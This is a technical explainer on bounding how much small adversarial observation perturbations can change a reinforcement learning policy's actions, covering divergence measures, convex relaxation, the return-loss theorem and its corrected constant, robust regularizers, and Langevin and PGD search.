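# Bounding worst-case action changes under small input perturbations by sampling and convex relaxation

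## What is being bounded, and what a lower and an upper bound mean

The worst-case action divergence of a neural network policy is the largest change that a small error in the policy's input can cause in its output. The input is an observation, such as the joint angles of a walking robot or the pixels of a video game. The output is an action, or a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. Reinforcement learning researchers estimate this quantity to test trained policies and penalize it during training to make policies less sensitive to input errors. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for most networks, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds instead. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound, since the maximum is at least as large as any change the search finds. A proof about the network gives an upper bound, which the maximum cannot exceed.

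### The agent and the error in its observation

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

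All of this assumes that the policy receives the true state, but sensor readings can be wrong. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The reading is slightly off, so the car makes a turn that would be safe at the reported position and crashes into a wall.

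Their formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, attributes such an error to an adversary that replaces the true state s with a perturbed observation ŝ. The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), but the environment still transitions from s, so the adversary can do harm only through the agent's action. In a robust Markov decision process, an older framework, the adversary instead changes the environment's transition probabilities (as if the robot had become heavier). A partially observable Markov decision process assigns fixed probabilities to observation errors, so it cannot express a worst case.

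The definition has changed little since. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use the same model in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and name both sensor noise and deliberate attack as causes of perturbation. Treating noise as an adversary is pessimistic, because a faulty sensor will seldom produce the most damaging reading. It is still useful, because a limit on the worst case holds for any noise within the permitted range, whatever its distribution.

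### The perturbation set

An adversary with no limits could show the policy any observation at all, and the problem would become trivial. Zhang and colleagues therefore confine it to a perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation that the adversary may show in place of s. The standard choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The ℓ∞ ball is a box centred on s with sides of length 2ε. Every coordinate can be wrong by the full ε at the same time, in any combination of directions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) also allows the ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole error to ε. The two sets differ a lot in high dimensions. With 17 coordinates, a corner of the box lies about 4.1ε from s in Euclidean distance, far outside the ℓ2 ball.

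The radius, also called the attack budget, depends on the task. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues set ε on normalised state coordinates to 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. Andam and colleagues still test at those radii six years later. For Atari games, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius in the 2020 experiments is 1/255, which is one step of brightness per pixel.

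These numbers are conventions, and every worst-case result depends on them. If a real sensor can err by more than ε, a guarantee over B(s) does not cover those larger errors. The box may also contain observations that no sensor would return, such as a combination of joint angles and velocities that the robot cannot physically reach.

### Measuring the change in action

With the set fixed, the quantity to bound is

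max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where D is the action divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output at ŝ differs from its output at s. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the problem in this general form and leave D open. The maximum belongs to a single state s. Training methods then sum or average it over the states that the agent visits.

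For policies that output a probability distribution, the most direct choice of D is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over actions, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities for continuous actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 at s, but chooses each with probability 0.5 at ŝ. The total variation distance is then (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The total variation distance also appears in the theorem linking action change to lost return.

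Total variation is awkward to compute for most continuous distributions, so researchers usually work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the expected value, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio P(a)/Q(a). It is zero when the distributions agree, has no upper limit, and in general changes if P and Q trade places. The two measures are connected by Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

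A small KL divergence therefore forces a small total variation distance, and a method that limits the first also limits the second.

What D looks like in practice depends on the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, usually gives a Gaussian policy for continuous actions: the network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the agent adds random noise with covariance Σ. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, Σ is the same for all states. Most of the general formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians then cancels, which leaves

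KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, with each direction measured in units of the policy's noise. The order of the two distributions no longer matters.

Total variation distance is not useful for comparing deterministic policies, because two different actions have no overlap and so are at distance 1, whether they differ by a millionth of a unit or are opposites. For deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains such policies, Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding hypothetical Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each action. For small changes, the total variation distance between the smoothed policies is proportional to d/σ, where d = ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the two actions. The quantity to maximise is therefore d.

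With a finite list of actions, there may be no useful notion of a small change. A deep Q-network (DQN) scores each action by estimating the return that would follow, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The total variation distance is 0 if the top-ranked action is the same at ŝ as at s, and 1 otherwise. Gradient methods can't use a quantity that jumps from 0 to 1, so Zhang and colleagues use a margin instead. They take a*, the action the agent would choose at s, and subtract its score at ŝ from the highest score of any other action at ŝ. If the largest margin over B(s) is below zero, no permitted perturbation changes the action.

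### A worked case

If a Gaussian policy has one action dimension and a standard deviation of 0.5, a perturbation that moves the mean action by 0.2 shifts it by 0.4 standard deviations. The KL divergence is then ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √(0.08/2) = 0.2.

For two Gaussians of equal variance there is also an exact formula, 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here it gives 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or about 0.159. The two distributions differ most in the probability that the action falls on the far side of the midpoint between their means, which is about 0.579 under one and 0.421 under the other. The bound from Pinsker's inequality is roughly a quarter larger than the exact value.

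Some texts define total variation without the factor of one half. The lemma behind the DDPG penalty of Zhang and colleagues does too, although their statement of Pinsker's inequality assumes the half. The lemma's formula gives about 0.317 for this case, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 only because the half is missing. The slip has no practical effect on their training method, since they tune the penalty weight, which absorbs any constant factor, but comparing numbers between papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

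The noise level matters as much as the shift. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same shift of 0.2 is two standard deviations, and the KL divergence rises to 2. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The true distance is about 0.683. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds total variation by √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is about 0.93 here and stays below 1 at any finite divergence. This bound is still loose, and the exact formula is better for Gaussians with equal covariance.

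With a shared covariance, KL divergence and total variation both increase with the same scaled distance between the means, so the same perturbation maximises D under either choice. A search for the worst input can therefore use whichever is easier to compute.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

The problem would be easy for a policy with no hidden layers. If the mean action is a weighted sum of the observation's coordinates with weights wᵢ, the largest shift over the box is ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, and the adversary reaches it by pushing each coordinate to the end of its range that matches the sign of its weight. With hidden layers, each unit in them applies a nonlinear function, for instance one that passes positive values and sets negative values to zero, and later layers combine the results. The divergence is then a non-convex function of ŝ with many separate peaks. A method that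 climbs uphill from one starting point can stop at a local maximum, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can be far from the global one.

Checking every perturbed state is also not feasible. The state has 17 coordinates in Walker2d, 111 in the four-legged Ant and 376 in Humanoid. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 10¹⁷ points for Walker2d, which would take about three years to check for a single state at a billion network evaluations per second. Even a fine grid could miss the maximum if it lies between grid points. Checking only the corners of the box reduces the count to 131,072 for Walker2d but leaves about 10¹¹³ for Humanoid, and because the network has hidden layers, the maximum need not lie at a corner.

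### The bracket

The divergence at any single ŝ in B(s) is a lower bound on the maximum divergence over B(s), whether ŝ comes from a random guess or from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a gradient search with added noise. A better search raises this bound, but never past the true maximum.

Second, convex relaxation gives a certified upper bound. It replaces the exact behaviour of the network with constraints that still permit everything the network can do but are loose enough to make the problem tractable. The maximum under these constraints is therefore at least as large as the true one. The bound is often an interval for each output of the network, as in the work of Andam and colleagues. For a Gaussian policy with independent noise in each action dimension, one turns the intervals into a bound on KL divergence by taking, in each dimension, the end of the interval farther from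 the mean action at s.

Together the two facts give

divergence at the worst input found ≤ worst-case action divergence ≤ certified upper bound

Return to the policy with standard deviation 0.5. Suppose that a search finds an observation in B(s) that moves the mean action by 0.2, and that a relaxation proves that no observation in B(s) moves it by more than 0.5. The worst-case KL divergence then lies between 0.08 and 0.5, and the worst-case total variation distance between about 0.159 and 0.383. (Pinsker's inequality would help only on the upper side, where it gives 0.5. A large KL divergence does not, through Pinsker, imply a large total variation distance.)

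The conclusion depends on how much movement the application can tolerate. If the robot is safe as long as its mean action moves by less than 0.1, the search has shown that the policy is fragile at this state, and anyone can check the input it found. If the robot can tolerate 0.6, the relaxation has shown that no counterexample exists at this state and radius. If it can tolerate 0.3, the two bounds do not determine whether the policy is safe. The true maximum may be 0.2, in which case the relaxation was loose, or 0.5, in which case the search missed the worst input. The width of the gap does not show which is true.

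If a bad input is found at one radius ε, the action change it causes is also a valid lower bound for every larger box, because those boxes contain the same input. A certified upper bound also holds for every smaller box, but it isn't guaranteed for larger ones.

The most common mistakes are to treat a failed search as proof of stability and a failed proof as evidence of fragility. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the Atari game Pong illustrate both. An ordinary DQN scored the maximum of 21 on unperturbed inputs and the minimum of −21 when projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient search, chose the perturbations. A second network, which they had trained against perturbations from the same kind of search, still scored 21 under that attack. Convex relaxation could not certify any of either network's actions, so the failed certificate did not distinguish the policy that lost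 every point from the one that withstood the attack. The second network's score also did not rule out a worse perturbation that the search had missed, and it measured points rather than action changes. Only a third network, trained with the relaxation, had a certificate for every action it took in the test games.

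## Why a bound on action change limits lost reward

Worst-case action divergence depends only on the policy network, so it can be bounded without knowing the environment's transition probabilities or rewards. But the user of a robot cares about the return, and a large change in action can be harmless while a small one sends the robot off a ledge. Zhang and colleagues connect the two by proving that an adversary can reduce the expected return by at most a constant times the worst-case total variation distance. The constant is usually too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee for a trained policy, but the theorem does give a reason to penalise action change during training.

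### The attacked agent as a different policy

In the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary is a function ν that maps each true state s to an observation ν(s) in B(s). Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), and since ν is fixed, this rule is also a policy that maps true states to action probabilities. An attacked agent therefore behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different, usually worse, policy, so any result that compares the returns of two policies can be used to compare the agent's returns with and without the attack.

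Let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) its expected return under the adversary that does the most damage. For a fixed policy, finding that adversary is a standard reinforcement learning problem in its own right. The adversary's "actions" are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It follows that a most damaging adversary exists whenever an ordinary problem of this kind has an optimal policy, and that it never needs to randomise. Zhang and colleagues compute Ṽ by repeating one update for every state:

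Ṽ(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ reward + γ Ṽ(next state) ], with the action drawn from π(·|ŝ)

Each round of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the values converge to the correct ones. The procedure needs a list of all states, all permitted observations and all transition probabilities. One can list these for a toy problem but not for a simulated humanoid with 376 continuous coordinates, so bounding V(s) − Ṽ(s) for realistic policies requires another method.

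### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, S1, S2 and S3. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one (from S3 it returns to S1). In S1, moving earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0. In S2 and S3, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one. (The transition table in their appendix contradicts the diagram beside it in places, but the values they report agree with the diagram.)

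Without an attack, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, which is worth 100 from every starting state. Under attack, the same policy is worth 0 because the adversary makes the agent choose the wrong action in every state. When the agent is in S1, the adversary shows it S2, so it stays. When it is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so it moves.

A policy that ignores its observation and chooses each action by coin flip earns 0.5 per step on average, which gives it a value of 50. Its value stays at 50 under attack because its action probabilities don't depend on what the adversary shows it.

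An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but this example does not. Six of its eight deterministic policies choose different actions in different states, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and keep their reward at 0. The policy that always stays earns 100 from S2 and S3 but 0 from S1. The policy that always moves collects a reward once every three steps, worth about 33 from each state. None of the eight earns 50 or more from all three states.

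No policy is best from every state, either. Such a policy would have to earn the full 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay with certainty whenever it observes S2 or S3. It would also have to stay whenever it observes S1, because otherwise the adversary would show it S1 in the other two states and reduce its return there. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of optimality probably does not suit this setting.

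Suppose instead that the agent in this example picks the rewarded action with probability q ≥ 0.5 when it sees the true state. Its return is 100q without an attack. When the adversary swaps the observations, the agent picks the rewarded action with probability 1 − q, so its return is 100(1 − q) and the loss is 100(2q − 1). The worst-case total variation distance, between the agent's action distributions at S1 and S2, is 2q − 1, so the loss is exactly 100 times this distance. At q = 0.6, for example, the return falls from 60 to 40 and the distance is 0.2.

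### The bound and its proof

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues extends this relation to every environment with bounded rewards, at the price of a much larger constant:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|

TV is the total variation distance, and max|R| is the largest absolute reward for any transition. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already bounded the difference in return between any two policies in terms of the average total variation distance between them. Zhang and colleagues apply this result to π and π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)), the policy that the attacked agent in effect follows.

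The proof measures how often the unattacked agent visits each state. A visit t steps after the start counts for (1−γ)γ^t, so the weights of all visits add up to 1. A policy's return is its average reward under these weights, divided by 1−γ. For instance, the coin-flipping agent has an average reward of 0.5 and a return of 0.5/0.01 = 50.

An attack lowers the return partly because the agent acts differently in states that it would have visited anyway. The action probabilities in state s change by 2·TV in total, so the expected reward of that step changes by at most 2·max|R|·TV. After averaging over visited states and dividing by 1−γ, this gives

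loss from different actions ≤ 2 max|R| / (1−γ) · average TV

Different actions also take the agent to different states. By a lemma in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the visiting weights of all states together change by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average TV. Every unit of changed weight alters the average reward by at most max|R|, and one divides by 1−γ once more:

loss from different states ≤ 2γ max|R| / (1−γ)² · average TV

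The most damaging adversary is unknown, but it must choose its observations from B(s). The total variation distance it causes at s is therefore at most the maximum over B(s), so the worst-case action divergence can replace that distance in the bound.

Adding the two losses gives a constant of 2 max|R|/(1−γ)², which is not the α in Theorem 5. Zhang and colleagues left out the division by 1−γ in the loss from different actions, so they have 2 max|R| where the correct expression is 2 max|R|/(1−γ). Andam and colleagues pointed out the omission in 2026 and restated the theorem:

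J(π) − J(π′) ≤ 2 max|R| / (1−γ)² · average over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

Here J is the expected return from the environment's usual starting states. At γ = 0.99 and max|R| = 1, the correction raises the constant by one percent, from 19,802 to 20,000.

Replacing the maximum over states with an average makes more difference. Suppose a perturbation can shift the action distribution by a total variation distance of 0.1 in states that carry one percent of the visiting weight, and has no effect elsewhere. The maximum is 0.1 but the average is 0.001, so the limit on the loss is a hundred times lower with the average. The average is also closer to what training programs compute. It is taken over the states the agent visits without an attack, so ordinary episodes are enough to estimate it.

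Even this is not quite possible during training, because the data come from the previous version of the policy. Andam and colleagues account for the mismatch by adding a term equal to twice the constant times the average total variation distance between the old and new versions. They drop this term in practice because PPO already discourages large updates.

### How large the constant is

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return lies between 0 and 100, so an adversary can reduce it by at most 100. The constant in the bound is 20,000, so the bound is informative only if the average worst-case total variation distance is below 100/20,000 = 0.005.

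This condition is very strict. For a Gaussian policy with one action dimension and a standard deviation of 0.5, it allows perturbations to move the mean action by only about 0.006. A shift of 0.2, which has a total variation distance of about 0.159, gives a bound of roughly 3,170 on a loss that can't exceed 100. For a DQN, the average is the share of visited states in which some permitted perturbation changes the action, so the bound is informative only if that share is below 1 in 200.

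A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues asked whether the term γ/(1−γ)² was tight or could be replaced by γ/(1−γ). A simple case shows that it could not. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and earns 1 for every step that ends on the ledge, with γ = 0.99. Without an attack it never steps off, and its return is 100. Under the worst perturbation it steps off with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing from then on. The total variation distance is then 0.001, and the return falls to about 90.9. With the reviewer's term, the constant would be 200 and the bound on the loss would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, but the actual loss is about 9.1.

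The ledge example also explains the square in the bound. With γ = 0.99, there are effectively 100 steps at which the robot can fall, and each fall loses about 100 in future reward. In the three-state example, a wrong action loses only one reward, and the agent can earn the next one from whichever state it reaches, so the total loss is only 100 times the total variation distance. How much the bound overstates the loss depends largely on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

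In the ledge example, the corrected constant gives a bound of 20 on the loss, about twice the true figure. Most of the excess comes from measuring rewards from zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from each one lowers both returns equally and leaves the loss unchanged, but it halves max|R|. The constant can therefore be reduced to 10,000, which makes the bound informative for total variation distances below 0.01 and lowers it to 10 in the ledge example. As the probability of a fall shrinks, the ratio of the true loss to this bound approaches 1, so no general bound that uses only γ, the range of rewards and the total variation distance can have a smaller constant.

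A variant of the ledge example shows that the 2020 constant is too small as well as wrongly derived. Suppose γ is 0.5, the robot earns 1 per step on the ledge and −1 per step from the fall onward, and the probability of a fall is 0.01 per step. The loss is then about 0.079, which exceeds the bound of 0.06 given by the original constant of 6 but is within the bound of 0.08 given by the corrected constant of 8.

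### Why action change may still be worth penalising

The constant is too large for most uses of the theorem as a safety guarantee, but its size matters less for training. The constant does not depend on the policy, so any reduction in the worst-case total variation distance lowers the bound on lost reward. If the distance is 0 in every state, no reward is lost, whatever the constant. A penalty on action change also needs no model of the environment and no episodes under attack.

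In training, a tuned weight replaces the constant. Zhang and colleagues try weights from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, and from 0.1 to 1,000 for DDPG depending on the task. Using the constant itself would make the penalty much larger than the return, and Andam and colleagues note that earlier work generally avoids it for this reason. Andam and colleagues do use it, estimating max|R| as the largest reward in recent episodes, but they rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before weighting it. They also derive bounds that combine the divergence with estimates of how good each action is.

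The evidence that the penalty works is experimental. In most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, penalised policies kept much more of their reward under attack than ordinary ones. The theorem does not show that the penalty helps, because reducing the upper bound on lost reward doesn't imply that less reward is lost while the bound is still far above 100.

The penalty can also reduce return when there is no attack. Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues suspected that ordinary performance would suffer if a good policy has to change sharply within a small neighbourhood. The three-state example is such a case. Every increase in q adds as much to the ordinary return as it takes from the return under attack, and a policy with no action change loses at least 39 of the 100 when it starts in S1. (The best such policy from S1 moves with probability about 0.1, whatever it observes.) The weight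 on the penalty determines how much ordinary return the trained policy loses.

### Three penalties for three kinds of policy

Zhang and colleagues call the penalty a robust regularizer and add it to the usual training loss. They replace the maximum over all states with a sum over sampled states. For each kind of policy, they also need a substitute for the total variation distance that gradient methods can reduce. Every version of the penalty still contains a maximum over B(s), which training has to either estimate by search or replace with a certified upper bound.

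**PPO.** Here the substitute is the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality holds for averages as well: the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. With a Gaussian policy whose covariance Σ is the same in every state, the penalty is

½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where Σₛ is the sum over sampled states and μ is the mean action. Because the penalty squares the shift, a shift twice as large counts four times as much, and the pressure on very small shifts almost vanishes. Yet for the bound to be informative in the example with a constant of 20,000, Pinsker's inequality would require an average KL divergence below 0.00005, which means very small shifts everywhere.

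**DDPG.** For these deterministic policies the substitute is d, the distance between the two actions. Theorem 6 of Zhang and colleagues gives the total variation distance between the policies smoothed with hypothetical Gaussian noise as √(2/π) · d/σ for small d, and the penalty is

√(2/π) · (1/σ) Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

Theorem 6 omits the factor of one half that the proof of Theorem 5 includes, so combining the two results without correcting for this would double the bound on lost reward. With the factor included, the distance is d/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4·d/σ.

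The theorem needs the agent to act with noise, but training does not, because there σ only scales the penalty. Without noise, any change in action, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1, so the bound is informative only if such changes are possible in very few states. More noise makes the bound stronger but the agent's actions less precise. Unlike the PPO penalty, this penalty is proportional to the size of the shift in action, so it keeps pushing the agent to reduce even small shifts.

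**DQN.** Here the substitute is the margin between the action scores Q, where a* is again the action that the network prefers at the true state s. The penalty is

Σₛ max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. Take c = 0.5. If the worst permitted observation gives some other action a lead of 0.3 over a*, the adversary can change the action, and the state adds 0.3 to the penalty. If a* still leads by 0.2 at the worst observation, the action is safe, but the state adds −0.2, and training keeps widening the lead. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the state adds −0.5 and further widening brings no benefit.

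This penalty allows the scores to change a great deal under perturbation as long as a* still has the highest score. It resembles the training of robust image classifiers, with a* as the correct label, and Zhang and colleagues note that other classification losses, such as cross-entropy, would also work. However, a* is the network's own choice, so the penalty discourages changes from a bad action as strongly as from a good one.

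## The case for searching for bad inputs: Langevin dynamics and gradient ascent

The most direct way to estimate the maximum in each of these penalties is to search B(s) for the observation that changes the action most. The search starts at or near the true state s, follows the gradient of the divergence uphill, and stays within B(s). The estimate is the divergence at the observation where the search stops.

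The main argument for searching is that it is easy to implement. The backpropagation used to train a policy can also compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the observation. A few lines of code therefore work for any differentiable policy, including recurrent ones, whereas convex relaxation needs a separate rule for each kind of nonlinear unit.

A search also never overestimates the worst-case action change, because every value it returns comes from an actual observation in B(s). A training penalty based on that value therefore penalizes the policy only for changes that some observation in B(s) causes.

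The search also requires only moderate computation. Zhang and colleagues found that ten gradient steps per state were enough for PPO and DDPG. Training slowed by less than a factor of ten, because in many environments the simulator takes up most of the training time.

However, a training update may lower the local maximum that the search found and leave a higher one elsewhere in the box. As Zhang and colleagues note, reducing the penalty therefore does not guarantee that the worst case shrinks.

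### Why plain gradient ascent never starts

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance Σ, write R(ŝ) for the KL divergence between the policy's outputs at s and at ŝ. Its gradient with respect to the observation is

∇R(ŝ) = J(ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where J(ŝ) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the mean action. At ŝ = s the last factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. A search that starts at s and only follows the gradient stays there forever and reports a divergence of 0.

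The problem arises with any divergence, not just the Gaussian formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions agree, so the true state is always a minimum. Attacks on image classifiers usually avoid this problem because they increase the classification loss, which is generally not at its minimum at the original image.

The attack that Zhang and colleagues use against DQN raises the cross-entropy between the network's action scores and its original choice a*. The gradient of that loss is generally not zero at s, so this search can also start there without noise.

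For DDPG, the quantity is the unsquared distance between two actions. Near s it behaves like |x| near zero, with a kink at the minimum and a steep slope on every side, so even a tiny step away from s gives a full-strength gradient.

With KL divergence, a tiny nudge gives only a tiny gradient. Take a policy with one action dimension and standard deviation σ, and let w be the gradient of the mean action at s. Close to s, each gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement along w by 1 + η‖w‖²/σ². Suppose η is 0.0075 and w has length 2. If σ is 0.5, the factor is 1.12, and ten steps enlarge the initial nudge only about three times. If σ is 0.1, the factor is 4, and ten steps would enlarge it about a million times if the edge of the box did not stop it. Searching from a small nudge is therefore harder when the policy has more action noise.

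### Langevin dynamics step by step

Zhang and colleagues considered second-order methods, which use the curvature of R as well as its slope, too expensive. Besides convex relaxation, they proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step. With the sign needed for maximisation, the update is

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η ∇R(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ξₖ ), starting from ŝ₀ = s

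One run for a single state goes as follows:

1. Set ŝ to the true state s.
2. Compute the gradient of R at ŝ, multiply it by the step size η, and add the result to ŝ.
3. Draw an independent standard normal number for each coordinate, multiply it by √(2η/β), and add it as well.
4. Project ŝ back into B(s). For the box, this means resetting any coordinate that is off by more than ε to the nearest permitted value.
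5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K updates, and report R at the final ŝ.

Since any visited observation gives a valid lower bound, a program can also keep the largest value it meets along the way.

The appendix of the 2020 paper has a minus sign before the gradient. With that sign, the update would move downhill, and each gradient step would undo part of the displacement from the noise. Andam and colleagues print a plus sign. The minus sign may have come from the attack that Zhang and colleagues run on finished policies. That attack minimises the negative of the divergence, so the minus sign is correct there.

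Andam and colleagues set the gradient step size η to ε/K, which is 0.0075 for Hopper with ε = 0.075 and K = 10. With this rule, a larger K makes each step smaller but doesn't let the search travel farther. A longer search requires raising K while holding η fixed.

The parameter β is an inverse temperature, so a larger β means weaker noise. In the Hopper example, β = 1 gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.122 per step, more than the radius of the box. Over half of the coordinates would land on a face of the box at the first step, and the search would amount to random guessing. With β = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 0.0012, or 1.6 percent of the radius, and the gradient has much more influence on the path.

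A good value of β also depends on the radius. The noise shrinks with the square root of η, so a box a hundred times smaller gets noise only ten times smaller. Training often starts with a radius near zero and gradually raises it to ε, so with a fixed β, the noise is largest relative to the box at the beginning.

The word "stochastic" in SGLD comes from its original use, where the gradient is estimated from a random subset of the data to save time. *Robust Approximate Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Barker Dynamics*, a 2024 paper on related sampling methods, traces SGLD to Welling and Teh, who introduced it in 2011 for Bayesian inference on large datasets. Here, the gradient of R for a given policy and state is exact, and the only randomness is the noise that the search adds.

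### What the convergence theory promises

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results showing that SGLD can escape saddle points and shallow local optima. According to the theory behind those results, if the steps are small and the search runs long enough, the time it spends near an observation ŝ becomes roughly proportional to exp(β R(ŝ)).

Suppose B(s) contains two peaks, with KL divergences of 0.5 and 0.3. At β = 10, the density is about 7 times higher at the taller peak. At β = 100, it is about 500 million times higher, so a search that has run long enough will almost certainly be near the taller peak.

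A high β also makes it much harder to leave the wrong peak. If the search has climbed to a divergence of 0.3 and must cross a valley where the divergence is 0, the waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.3β). This factor is about 20 at β = 10 and about 10¹³ at β = 100.

Such valleys are common in this problem. With one action dimension, some observations in the box usually raise the mean action and others lower it. The mean changes continuously, so every path between the two groups passes through an observation that leaves the mean unchanged. The search starts in this valley, and the early noise largely determines which side it climbs. If the largest possible shift lowers the mean but the noise pushes the search toward observations that raise it, ten steps will probably be too few for the search to reverse direction.

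The formal guarantees apply to much longer searches. Gelfand and Mitter proved in 1991 that a noisy gradient search converges to the global optimum in the limit of infinitely many steps if the step size and the noise both shrink slowly enough. In 2017, Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky bounded the number of steps needed to come close to the global optimum, but their bound can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates and with β. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (a different Zhang) showed in the same year that a polynomial number of steps is enough to reach an approximate local optimum, which is a much weaker goal.

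Andam and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lamperski for the projected form. The analysis covers non-convex functions on bounded convex sets such as the box, and the number of steps it requires grows slightly faster than exponentially with the dimension.

Ten steps are far too few for the global guarantees. Even if the required number only doubled with each added coordinate, it would equal the number of corners of the box, which is far too many steps to run for Humanoid. The ten steps are also equal in size, whereas most methods of this kind converge to the correct distribution only if the step size shrinks to zero. *Robust Approximate Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Barker Dynamics* notes that shrinking the step size also makes these methods explore more slowly.

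The theory therefore gives no reason to believe that the value after ten steps is close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the noise was enough in practice to move the search away from s.

### Random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs when the aim is to maximise. For the box, the usual update is

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η sign(∇R(ŝₖ)) )

where the sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. If no coordinate may move by more than η in one step, then moving each one by the full η in its uphill direction gives the largest gain to first order. The size of the gradient no longer matters, so a weak slope does not slow the search down.

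PGD still cannot leave s under KL divergence, because the gradient there is zero and so is its sign. A random starting point in the box solves this, and later steps need no noise. Random starts also help single-step attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Wong and colleagues with making these attacks more efficient by adding random starts.

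K steps of size ε/K are just enough to move from s, the center of the box, to a face. A search that starts at a random point near one face needs steps of about 2ε/K to reach the opposite face, because K steps of ε/K would take it only to the middle.

Restarts reduce the risk that the search climbs to the smaller of two peaks in the divergence. If each start is equally likely to lead to either peak, ten independent starts all miss the larger one with a probability of about 0.1 percent. The program keeps the largest divergence it finds, so an additional start can raise the lower bound but never reduce it. Ten starts take ten times as much computation as one, which is acceptable for testing a finished policy but would slow training considerably if repeated in every update.

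For a single action dimension, an easier way around the obstacle is to search the box once for the largest mean action and once for the smallest. Neither objective generally has a minimum at s, so both searches can start there without noise. The larger of the two shifts gives the larger divergence. With several action dimensions, this does not fully solve the problem, because the worst observation may shift several of them moderately instead of one as far as possible.

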